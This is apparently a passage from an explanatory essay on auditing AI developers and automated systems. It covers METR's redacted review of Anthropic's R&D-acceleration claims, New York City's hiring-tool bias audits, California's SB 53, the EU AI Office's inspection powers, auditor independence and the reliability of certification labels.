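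According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

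This makes the redactions much less misleading than silent ones. Readers know roughly where they are relying on METR's judgement. But they can't tell whether another expert would have read the evidence differently, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately, which readers of the public report could not do. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was not false, but "about 2" would have told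 readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

An auditor can also agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

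### New York City's hiring audits

METR's work depended on Anthropic's cooperation, but New York City tried to make audits compulsory with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

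The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool puts 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women through to an interview. The impact ratio for women is

24 ÷ 40 = 0.6

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees.

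In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how well the law was working by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. When a report is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. They can count the missing training-data summaries in Europe because model releases are public, but nobody outside a company sees it install hiring software. The published audits may also be unrepresentative, since an employer with an embarrassing ratio has more reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

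The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. A public register of employers that use such tools would have let anyone see the gaps without an audit.

### State safety frameworks and the EU's AI Office

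California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication but no audit. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes how far they involved outside evaluators. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including false statements about these risks. Developers may redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

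In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it. Without an auditor, the public can read a developer's promises but can hardly tell whether it keeps them. The frameworks still help auditors by giving them a standard. METR could judge that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold only because Anthropic had written one down. But a developer that sets its own standard, and is penalized for breaking it, may promise as little as it can.

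Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation from their developers, which METR needs. It can demand documents from developers, request access to the models, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that a developer risks a fine just for refusing a request for information.

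The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the models the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk got additional questions. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The illustrator could use the complaints channel to report that a developer has published no training-data summary,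 though she might never see the developer's reply.

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. If all 36 staff did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could complete about 58 such investigations annually, or roughly two for each of 30 developers. But they also have to read documents, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases. The Office will therefore have to choose its targets carefully or rely heavily on outside experts.

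### Independence and box-ticking

Outside experts are scarce, and they often know the people they examine. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

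Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of the principle by ruling out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has given METR's team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

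Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings about the August report. Those findings are some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but they don't resolve the point about authority. METR can tell the public that a threshold has probably been crossed, but it can't make Anthropic act, and it might lose its access if Anthropic disliked its reports. METR depends on other companies too. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have also supplied it with access and tokens. It also gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator that wants a second opinion may end up asking the same people.

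An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of how much independence matters. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. AI auditors also have to make judgements that are harder to repeat than a pollution reading. But all of these reforms would be possible for AI, and they don't depend on finding more honest auditors.

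Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Finally, they call for a body like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal, which would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors have more reason to do their work properly if they expect someone to repeat it.

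Even an independent auditor can treat an audit as a checklist. Under Local Law 144, for example, an auditor can calculate every ratio correctly without asking whether the tool works. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures and pursue problems they come across. This added discretion makes it harder for anyone else to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for audits in the usual sense. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure that risk. She thinks safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on opaque judgement, so the evidence itself should be open. Her argument is strong for new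 kinds of risk, where a confidential verdict gives other researchers nothing to learn from or correct. It's much weaker for the illustrator's question, because an inspector needs no new science to establish whether a developer's files include a particular portrait.

Redaction makes Cotra's problem worse, and the company being examined currently decides what to redact. Anthropic's reason for protecting details of its training is plausible, but a company could use the same power to hide something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A regulator could also read the full report and decide how much to publish, as EU authorities and courts can already do with secret credit-scoring methods.

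### Audit labels and public trust

Few people will read an audit report, so some organisations reduce the result to a label. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) studied such labels in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, using 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people chosen to match the population. A label increased people's trust in the AI systems described to them and their willingness to use those systems. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis or loans. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy but were less sure it could show how well a model performs.

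The survey can't show whether this trust was deserved, because the systems were hypothetical and none was better than another. To apply Jacovi and colleagues' test, researchers would have to make a certified system worse and check whether it loses the label.

Some websites have displayed seals they didn't deserve. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals, and a 2011 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly to keep them out. Members of a stricter scheme run by the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. Visitors to those sites couldn't tell from the seal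 whether a review had been done.
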